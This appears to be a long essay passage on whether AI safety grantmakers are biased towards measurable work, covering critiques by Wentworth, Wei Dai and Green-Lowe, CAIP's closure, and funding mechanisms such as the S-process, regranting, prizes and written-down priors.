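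Another commenter agreed that much empirical work misses the hard problems but thought Wentworth was wrong to write off the field. The commenter pointed out that language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers, yet those networks turned out to be a big step towards general AI. Wentworth answered that most work in any field is bad, but he was worried by how bad the most popular alignment work was. He suggested asking whether a result would still be useful once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, since solving it would probably require changing many other things.

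The commenter pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, but there people had overlooked simple empirical work. Many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and almost nobody noticed a now-famous paper on how such models improve with scale. At the time, it was unclear whether these results were a first step towards general intelligence or a curiosity. The commenter thought interpretability was in a similar position.

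Wentworth doesn't count interpretability as part of the work he was attacking, and he said it could plausibly deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Interpretability made up about a quarter of the technical output listed for 2025, so his complaint leaves out a large part of the field.

Other respondents defended tractable work because it provides feedback. Theorists get few signs that they are heading anywhere useful, and people reason badly over long chains of abstraction when nothing corrects them. Someone else argued that Alice, who in the story gives up on getting AI systems to report what they know, may have given up too soon. The theoretical objections to that project show that it fails in the worst case, but a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work.

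An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as a rare exception, also disagreed with him. The organiser called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and defended work on debate and oversight. Because the organiser shared some of Wentworth's concerns and stood to gain from his verdict, this reply is more credible than one from a researcher defending their own grant.

Theory may also have lost support for reasons largely unrelated to measurement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of the field, developed and promoted agent foundations. A researcher it had once supported recalled that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The same researcher thought MIRI had been poorly organised and had engaged too little with earlier research. A funder who gave up on theory because of MIRI may have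 inferred too much from one organisation's failure, which is a different mistake from favouring work that is easy to measure.

Some people in these discussions blame measurement. One wrote that safety funding had leaned heavily towards technical work, probably because its success is easier to gauge, but gave no figures. Another noted that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions, which led someone to ask how a funder could have known to back them. A commenter who had looked up their correspondence offered a partial answer. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500. Nobody in the thread knew how many were about science, but a funder could have asked the people they wrote to what they thought.

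Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that the foundation had too few grantmakers for this work and had struggled to hire more. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent, "shovel-ready" ones. This explanation may be true, but there could still be bias, because a project that tries to define a problem will rarely look shovel-ready.

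### Problems that leaders don't understand

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divides problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. Suppose leaders know of three unsolved problems and will hold back a powerful AI system until researchers solve them, but don't understand two others. Once researchers solve all three, the company releases the system with the other two unsolved. Researchers could instead give leaders a new reason to wait by getting them to understand one of those two.

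Wei Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems can have low or even negative value. He thinks making a hidden problem understandable is almost as good as solving it, and more important than working directly on either kind of problem.

He says in a single sentence that problems leaders find hard to understand are likely to be hard for researchers and funders to understand too, and hence neglected. He gives no evidence from grants. The closest thing in the discussion is a remark by a philosopher he cites, who thought such questions were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers.

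A funder can also understand a problem but be unable to measure progress on it, as with building trust among officials. And a researcher could publish ten papers on a problem the funder has never thought about. So Wei Dai's argument supports the complaint about measurability bias only where funders overlook or don't understand a problem and progress on it is also hard to measure. This is often the case in philosophy, which accounts for much of the list he published a few days later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. The list includes the possibility that human morality is largely a product of status games, and the risk that people who gain enormous power through AI will be corrupted by it.

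One commenter doubted that leaders would delay releasing AI systems until the problems they already know about were solved. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release systems regardless, solving a known problem makes the released system safer without shortening the time before release. But explaining a hidden problem would also achieve less, because its main expected benefit was to delay release.

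The same commenter suggested, without claiming it was true, that well-understood problems tend to be the important ones. They did suspect that many problems on any list of overlooked ones had been "neglected for good reason". They asked for an example of an alignment problem that once looked like navel-gazing and now looks obviously important. When Wei Dai pointed to a list of philosophical questions, the commenter replied that most could wait until someone had built a highly capable AI system, as long as it accepted correction. Wei Dai answered that people might make poor use of the power to correct it, since morality is unsolved.

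Wei Dai himself raised another objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that work on some well-understood problems may be a step towards solving hidden ones. For example, training today's models on human ratings might teach researchers what they will need to know to align much more capable models. Wei Dai replied that he would still ask whether there were even less understood problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter argued that this kind of training often makes the hidden problems worse.

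The argument also depends heavily on a sharp division between understood and hidden problems. If understanding comes gradually, trying to solve a half-understood problem may be a good way to explain it, and a funder would have no reason to prefer explanation to solutions.

### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's complaint concerns governance. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws. He wrote the seven posts of *An Activist View of AI Governance* in May and June 2025, while CAIP was running out of money. In the first post, he warned that CAIP would have to close within 30 days.

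Using public websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks this is backwards, because policy research does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is much less useful when there are few advocates.

Green-Lowe did not publish the list, but he said he would consider showing it to people with a specific concern about his method, and he pointed out that anyone could rebuild it from public information. He left out CAIP's ten employees because he expected them to leave the field. If all ten count as advocates, the ratio falls to about 3.1. This does not change the broad picture much, but the figures are headcounts based on job titles and do not measure how funders divided their money.

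In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, Tristan Williams, a former CAIP research fellow, tried to estimate how much AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. He found that it received less than 2% of publicly reported grants, but many such grants are private, and his 90% confidence interval for the true share was 1% to 15%. He also conceded that the line between research and advocacy is blurry, since some think tanks write their reports with policymakers.

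Green-Lowe blames the imbalance on who works for the funders. He looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and sorted them by background:

| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear experience of political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Possible experience | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A little experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
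| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives 3.8 researchers per advocate, which Green-Lowe rounds to four. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the weights. The ratio drops to 2.2 if all five in the second row count fully as advocates, and rises to 5.4 if the ten with a little experience don't count as advocates. Some of the five were jobs that Longview was still trying to fill.

Green-Lowe's total of 31 is plausible. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. But Green-Lowe left out the anonymous recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so some influential people are missing.

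Researchers outnumber advocates among grantmakers by 3.8 to 1, but this may not explain the grants. The ratio in the field is almost the same (3.6 to 1), so funders who hired from the field would have ended up with about this mix even if they had no preference for research.

### What the funders replied

In a letter that Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it had an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, partly because their tax treatment makes funding scarce. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and was not sufficiently persuaded by its lobbying record. Longview said it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity.

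Green-Lowe found these answers too vague to act on. Donors eventually told him other groups were more cost-effective, but not which effects they meant or how they measured them, and he suspected their standard was "vibes-based". One Long-Term Future Fund manager described using roughly such a method in the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, saying they seldom calculate a grant's value and more often compare the grant, sometimes only implicitly, with one that barely deserves funding.

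Open Philanthropy had also given a general reason for funding little advocacy. A member of its AI governance team wrote that the foundation was very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. It had therefore spent mostly on training people and on basic knowledge rather than campaigns for particular measures. The strategy is coherent but gets harder to defend as the expected arrival of dangerous systems gets closer, as Williams argues when he complains that funders behave as if they had decades.

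Williams also accepts that failed advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes money. He thinks this justifies a higher bar for advocacy, but not one as high as funders have set.

Funders did support some advocacy. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several lobbying groups, including CAIP. Williams says people familiar with the funding scene blamed CAIP's troubles mainly on its own mistakes, such as hiring too fast, and persuaded him to give those mistakes more weight.

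### Familiarity or measurability

CAIP's experience fits poorly with the claim that funders favour whatever they can count. According to Williams, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them, and appeared in 46 pieces of media coverage. It also got three congressional offices to accept its changes to draft bills. Green-Lowe had even sent a 15-page estimate of how many "microdooms" (one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe) CAIP averted to one donor, who was by then giving only to animal charities.

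The research that Green-Lowe thinks funders prefer is, if anything, harder to assess. Funders can count governance papers and citations, but Green-Lowe argues that nobody can explain who is supposed to read most of these papers or what those readers would do differently. He wants funders to measure more, and suggests scoring applicants on measures such as meetings, papers, videos or laws per dollar. By contrast, his former colleague Williams thinks funders often favour groups with immediate, concrete outputs, which hurts ambitious advocacy because its effects are diffuse and slow.

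It helps to compare kinds of work that are familiar to research-trained grantmakers with kinds that are easy to count:

| Work | Easy to count outputs? | Familiar to researchers? | Alleged treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress | Yes | No | Neglected |
| Early AI safety videos | Yes | No | Neglected |
| Abstract governance research | Yes, but effects are obscure | Yes | Favoured |
| Conceptual alignment research | No | To some | Neglected |

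The row on videos comes from ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*. The fund's team says that, while at the Long-Term Future Fund, it was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos, at a time when other funders were sceptical of technical communication outside academic papers. Videos have public view counts, so a preference for countable results should have helped Miles. The team is praising its own foresight, but the story fits Green-Lowe's account better than it fits measurability bias.

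In the first three rows, familiarity predicts the alleged treatment better than countability does. Only conceptual alignment research fits the usual complaint, and in that case the two explanations are hard to separate. This comparison rests on allegations, and funders could reasonably have ignored CAIP's totals if they thought the meetings had changed little. Williams himself says of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know".

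Other critics offer reputation as a third explanation. The head of one organisation that had lost Open Philanthropy's support listed more than a dozen founding figures of the field, many of them conceptual thinkers, who he believed could no longer get the foundation's money. He blamed its fear of controversy and its main donor's politics. The foundation's governance team disputed much of this but confirmed that the donor did not see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy. If the critic is even partly right, some conceptual researchers lost funding because of who they were or what else they had said, and better measurement of their work would not have helped them.

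### Complaints that funders are too lenient

Some testimony suggests that AI safety donors give money for vague work too easily. The best example is Green-Lowe's own *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, in which he recalls that several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after a single half-hour video call. Finding a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money to pay that person for a year took about one. CAIP was young and had few results to show, so these donors can't have been insisting on countable impact. A year later, CAIP had far more countable results but couldn't raise enough money to survive.

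Green-Lowe also thinks funders of governance research are too lenient, because they pay for abstract papers without asking how the papers would prevent a disaster. Wentworth, by contrast, thinks alignment funding goes to work that is too concrete. Both could be right, but a general bias towards measurable work would not explain both complaints.

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner objected to the theoretical research that Wentworth would like more of. He described Christiano's work at the time as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs. He was sceptical because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He was criticising a research direction rather than a funder's decision to support it.

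### Witnesses with a stake

Rejected applicants would complain even if every funder were unbiased. Suppose that 1,000 groups apply for grants, funders correctly reject 900 of them, and 5% of those write about it in public. Readers would see 45 stories of neglect, many of them sincere and well argued. Readers can therefore learn little about bias from the number of complaints unless they also know how good the rejected projects were.

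Green-Lowe had the most to gain, since he needed about $1.6 million a year to keep his team. The Center for AI Policy still asks on its website for about $150,000 a month, for at least six months, to restart. Wei Dai recommends a kind of explanatory work that he says makes up much of his own output, though he was not asking for money. The empirical researchers who answered Wentworth were defending their field. Grantmakers also defend their own judgement when they explain a rejection.

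A commenter on CAIP's appeal warned donors about adverse selection, arguing that when every major funder has passed on a group, there is usually a reason, and funders have little incentive to publish it. The commenter would have donated only if they had a good idea of the reason or knew enough to judge CAIP independently. Others trusted their own judgement, including one who gave $10,000 and another who gave $30,000.

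Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Examples include Wentworth's concession about interpretability, Williams's admission that CAIP's mistakes mattered more than he had thought, and Favaloro's admission that his team was too small. The rejection letters are also useful because anyone can read them and see that they contain no scores. The most useful testimony would come from people with inside knowledge and nothing to gain, such as former grantmakers who could describe good conceptual projects they turned down and explain why.

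## How grantmakers try to correct for what they cannot measure

AI safety funders use several methods to keep hard-to-measure work from being passed over. Most of these methods give individuals more discretion, and a few try to correct the estimates. Funders have published much more about how these methods work than about whether they lead to better grants.

### Long shots and trusted people

A funder who practises hits-based giving doesn't need every project to show results. ARM Fund compares its approach to venture capital. A niche policy proposal may have no effect, but it could change what a national government does.

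A funder that makes grants with a low chance of success can hardly tell whether it is choosing well. If it makes 20 grants, each with a 5% chance of a large success, there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail. If it had chosen badly and each grant had only a 2% chance, that figure would be 67%. A round with no large successes is therefore weak evidence of bad choices.

The successes that funders talk about also tend to be easy to see. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving cites a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project that became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time. ARM Fund's team considers its first grant to Robert Miles one of its best, and mentions the hundreds of thousands of people he has reached. Conceptual work that changed how a dozen researchers think might never be cited this way. If funders use these examples to decide what to back next, they can reintroduce the bias.

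ARM Fund's voting rule may also work against long shots. Its managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. With a threshold of 2.75, four managers would approve a project they each scored 3 but reject one that two scored 5 and two scored 0, although a project that divides experts may be more likely to be a hit.

Grantmakers can also judge the applicant and the reasoning behind a grant instead of its outputs. Levine (2019) writes in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* that many of Open Philanthropy's favourite grants went, with no conditions attached, to people who were excellent at something their field needed. Staff tried to be sceptical of their urge to direct the work. They also wrote down the best argument that a grant would achieve nothing and explained why it didn't persuade them. The foundation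 recorded predictions about its grants and used them when deciding on renewals, but it stopped publishing them, so outsiders can't check how well it judged people.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets several people with different views each direct part of the money. Its method, the S-process, works roughly like this:

1. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, picks a group of recommenders.
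2. For each applicant they might support, the recommenders draw a curve that shows how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant grows.
3. They discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
5. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. On each turn, a recommender gives a small amount ($1,000 in a 2021 round) to the applicant who would make the best use of it, given what everyone has already assigned.
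6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose two recommenders, Dana and Eli, have $300,000 each and assign it in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much good they think each applicant's first, second and third $100,000 would do.

| Applicant | Dana's values | Eli's values |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 7, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Training course | 5, 4, 3 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Policy group | 4, 3, 2 | 8, 6, 4 |

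Dana first funds the theory group, and Eli funds the course. Dana then chooses the theory group again, because its second $100,000 is worth 7 to her and nothing else is worth more than 4. Eli chooses the policy group, because its first $100,000 is worth 8 to Eli and the course's second is worth 7. On their last turns, Dana funds the theory group again and Eli funds the course again. The theory group ends up with $300,000, the course with $200,000 and the policy group with $100,000.

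If Dana and Eli had averaged their values and funded the best options first, the theory group would have received only $100,000, the course $300,000 and the policy group $200,000. The S-process gives more than averaging would to a project that one person values highly and others don't.

It also doesn't require a common unit. The software never compares Dana's numbers with Eli's, so nobody has to decide how many trainees a theorem is worth. But Tallinn has to decide how far to trust Dana. If he gave her $100,000 and Eli $500,000, the applicants would receive the same amounts as they would from averaging.

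The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a round with 12 recommenders and $34.3 million in recommended grants. Some of the money went to conceptual researchers, with $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, compared with $289,000 for MATS.

A few recommenders can supply most of a group's funding. Three recommenders on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, supplied $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. They also supplied nearly all of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, a group that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. A simulated recommender in the same round, which averaged everyone's curves, allocated nothing to either group. Averaging might still have funded them, since the simulated recommender may have allocated nothing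 only because others had already funded both groups.

Most of the money for both groups came as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. A group that wins over one recommender may therefore still have to persuade donors who want countable results.

The method also doesn't distinguish work a grantmaker thinks is useless from work he thinks is dangerous. Eli may have given the theory group a zero for either reason, and Dana can fund it in both cases unless he talks her out of it.

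Recommenders can also struggle to turn their views into curves. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed them after the critic objected. The critic still thought SFF's grants probably do more than half as much good as a better system could with the same budget. This is an impression, but the critic had no obvious reason to flatter SFF.

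### Independent regrantors

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the S-process but finds it better suited to organisations than to individuals. Manifund's regranting programme can handle smaller grants. It gives experts their own budgets to spend without convincing a committee.

According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each. The largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It received $365,000 from five regrantors. One of them, Neel Nanda, had asked it to apply. Another, Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought had opened up research areas that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered or prioritised. His comment is useful evidence about preparatory work because he built on that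 work himself.

Three regrantors also gave $80,000 to research on acausal interactions, in which agents affect one another's choices by reasoning about each other without any contact. Few projects seem harder to measure. Thomas Larsen, who gave half of the money, had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things.

References like these can also lead a circle of friends to repeat the same mistake. Two of the four regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed connections or possible conflicts of interest. Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, so readers can at least see these disclosures. It hasn't published a comparison of these grants' results with those of grants chosen by a committee.

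### Longer grants and reserved budgets

Longer grants give slow work time to produce results. Open Philanthropy gave the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology five years of funding because it expected the centre to need time to hire and build expertise. Levine thought that two or three years would often be enough for a small organisation, whose plans may change quickly. For the framing paper in the earlier example, a three-year grant would last until the first signs of take-up should have appeared, while a five-year grant would continue long after a bad sign.

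A funder can also let grantees decide how to spend the money. SFF labels nearly all its 2025 grants as general support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF recommender four times, argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that people do worse work when they constantly have to make it legible to funders. He lives on general support himself, so he has seen its benefits but isn't a neutral witness. The best outside evidence is the Howard Hughes study, which mostly concerns scientists who had already proved themselves.

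Reserving a budget for one kind of work means it doesn't have to compete with other kinds for that money. The Alignment Project had £27 million for alignment research, and UK AISI reports more than 800 applications and 60 initial grantees. None of that money can go to a general training course. But reviewers can still prefer the alignment proposals with the most measurable results, so theoretical work may still go unfunded.

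Funders can reserve money for measurable work too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund created a separate climate round in 2026, partly because carbon emissions are relatively easy to measure. The fund's budgets are also flexible. It expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $14 million. Recommenders also often supported applications from outside their own track.

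### Paying for past work

A funder can wait until the value of a project is clearer and then reward the people who did it. Mowshowitz favours this approach and sees a strong case for rewarding the AI Futures Project this way. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up what looked like most of his net worth when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely. SFF recommended $2,035,000 for the project in 2025, as general support rather than as a prize. Manifund's records include a retroactive grant of about $1,000 for presenting a poster at a workshop.

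Prizes would have to be large to support preparatory work. The framing paper, for example, had a 3% chance of leading to a method that a major developer adopts. If the paper cost $150,000, a prize for adoption would have to be $5 million for the researchers to break even on average. A prize for the first step, take-up by another group, would need to be only $375,000, because that step had a 40% chance of happening.

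Researchers hoping to win a prize would need money to live on while they waited, and most would want extra for the risk. Prizes therefore suit people with savings or patient backers. The judges would also have to recognise a paper's contribution several years later.

### Creating the missing project

Coefficient Giving's practice of finding founders for missing projects could especially help preparatory work. A funder who plans a whole sequence of projects has a reason to pay for the first step, while funders who make isolated grants would all rather pay for the last one.

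A grantmaker who replied to lukeprog's post said that a colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing information security problems, and that Heron had started new programmes to address them. The shortlist can improve security only if people act on it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, pays for this kind of groundwork separately. Its Launch Sequence offers $10,000 for a project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a published idea. The person who describes the problem doesn't have to solve it, because the institute helps find funders and a project leader.

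According to lukeprog, creating projects takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and the foundation closed an open call for proposals to free up that time. This removed a route to funding for people whose ideas weren't on the staff's list. In 2019, Levine described the foundation as wary of directing grantees and of elaborate plans that depended on grantees' work fitting together. Its staff now rely more on their own view of what the field needs, so a problem they overlook may go unfunded. lukeprog reports strong success with the new approach but gives no figures.

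SFF would find this approach difficult. Commenters on *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* pointed out that recommenders serve for a few months and can't promise a potential founder any money. One commenter, who tries to create projects in another field, said each takes at least days of work and more often weeks or months.

### Repairing the estimates

Funders who want to keep using estimates can write down a prior for the value they can't measure. Suppose a group briefs officials, and a funder values the briefings themselves at 4 units. If the funder leaves the resulting trust out of the calculation, it in effect values that trust at zero. The funder could instead decide, before reading any applications, that projects of this type build trust worth 12 units on average. The total would then be 16, just above the earlier funding bar of 15.

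A funder could justify almost anything by its choice of prior, so it should use the same prior for every project of a given type and revise it as results come in. No AI safety funder is known to publish such a prior, though many grantmakers presumably have one in mind.

Ranges help show which estimates are gambles. A course that will almost certainly produce 14 to 18 units and a theory project with a 5% chance of producing 320 units can both have an average of 16. From the range, the funder can see that more information could change the decision, though the range doesn't make the theory project more valuable. Ranges also depend on the judgment of the people who write them, and most of the researchers in Sempere's experiment gave at least some ranges that contradicted their own earlier ones.

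A funder can also compare each project only with others of its kind, as SFF does in its theme rounds. Theory proposals then don't have to compete with courses that can count their graduates. But somebody still has to set the budget for theory, and the funder might spend it even if all the proposals were poor.

Sometimes it makes sense to pay for information. ARM Fund's team made its first grant to Miles partly to find out whether videos could work. Funders would learn much less from a trial like that in theory research, where a few months may produce nothing that anyone can judge, so paying for expert review may be better there.

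Levine describes another test that suits work done for other organisations. Open Philanthropy asked people in a field whether they would rather receive a grant themselves or have the money go to a group that offered them training or support. A funder could ask alignment teams the same question about the hypothetical project to define what it means for a system to accept correction. If several teams would each give up $50,000 for a good definition, the funder would have evidence of its value before anyone had used it. The test would miss problems that the teams don't yet know they have.

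### What measurement protects against

Defenders of measurement rightly stress that all the methods that rely on judgement can produce claims nobody can later prove wrong, such as a funder's statement that an organisation "seems great". 80,000 Hours, by contrast, could discover its overstatement because it had made specific claims about individual people, some of which Ajeya Cotra then checked.

Outsiders can also dispute numbers more easily than impressions. Miles and Trazzi could show that Abramovitch and Austin had miscounted their viewing time. The Center for AI Policy could do little with a letter saying that it had not persuaded its funder, because it couldn't correct that impression without knowing what it was based on.

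Favouritism may be the greatest danger when grantmakers rely on judgement instead of counts. A commenter under lukeprog's post pointed out that the four early-career grantmakers named as successful hires had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. People with similar backgrounds may recognise the same kinds of talent and miss others, though the shared backgrounds don't show that these grantmakers favour people like themselves. A recommender in an early SFF round thought that applicants gained from knowing insiders and having a legible story about their impact. If so, relying on judgement doesn't reliably remove the preference for legible work.

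A course organiser who knows nobody in the field can still report that 12 graduates now work in AI safety. The funder may discount the figure, but it doesn't depend on a friend's recommendation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argues that the S-process offers some protection. In his view, people who work for one foundation share a reputation and so have reason to defend one another's choices, while independent evaluators with different worldviews can criticise each other's. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* counters that evaluators also compete to please the donor, which gives them reason to say what the donor wants to hear.

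Some animal advocates also favour measurement because animals, unlike people, can't sit on a charity's board or say whether it is helping them. Without measurement, donors would have only people's opinions of one another, and skilled networkers could keep winning grants for work that helps no animals.

Part of this argument applies to AI safety. Many of the people who would benefit from a lower risk of extinction don't exist yet. Those alive today can vote and protest, but they can't tell whether a grant has made them safer. AI safety funders therefore need outside checks at least as much as animal charities do.

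AI safety grantmakers have much worse counts to work with than animal charities do. An animal charity can count the hens that leave cages, which is close to the good it wants to do, but counting an AI safety group's papers or trainees is far from measuring risk. This supports recording predictions, publishing reasons and having outsiders review grants much more than it supports ranking projects by their output.

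### Too few people to judge

Good judgement takes time, and SFF asks each recommender for 30 hours of work. If the 12 recommenders in its 2025 round had worked only that long, they would have recommended about $95,000 in grants per hour of work. The 2026 round had around 200 applications, so 30 hours would allow nine minutes for each. SFF's staff replied to the critic that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50, which would allow 36 minutes for each, before any meetings. The critic doesn't remember reading any application in full.

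Mowshowitz often spends far more than 30 hours and has still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Under that pressure, people fall back on reputation, connections and whatever they can grasp quickly, so a method that depends on judgement can reproduce the bias it was meant to correct.

Other funders respond to the shortage by considering fewer people. *Grantmaking*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, says the organisation considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it can't evaluate more. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications and says the programme turned down some good ideas because it couldn't examine them in enough depth.

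Marcus Abramovitch doubts that the shortage of grantmakers is so severe. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the more relevant number is how many people could work in the field if they had funding, but Abramovitch was not convinced. If he is right, funders have enough time to judge existing groups carefully, though perhaps not to create many new ones.

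Dividing the work among evaluators by specialty might help. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new platform that uses the S-process but lets evaluators ignore applications outside their areas, so a specialist in theory could spend all their time on theory. Habryka launched the platform in July 2026, with about $20 million expected in the first round.

The platform's fees may instead push evaluators towards large grants to well-known organisations. *Lightcone Commons* pays them 2% of the money they direct, which is $3,000 for a $150,000 grant. That is also the most that the funder in the earlier example should pay to have a conceptual application reviewed. But evaluators earn nothing for applications they reject, so someone who recommends one in ten would average $300 per application. They would earn far more per hour by recommending a $5 million grant to a well-known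 organisation.
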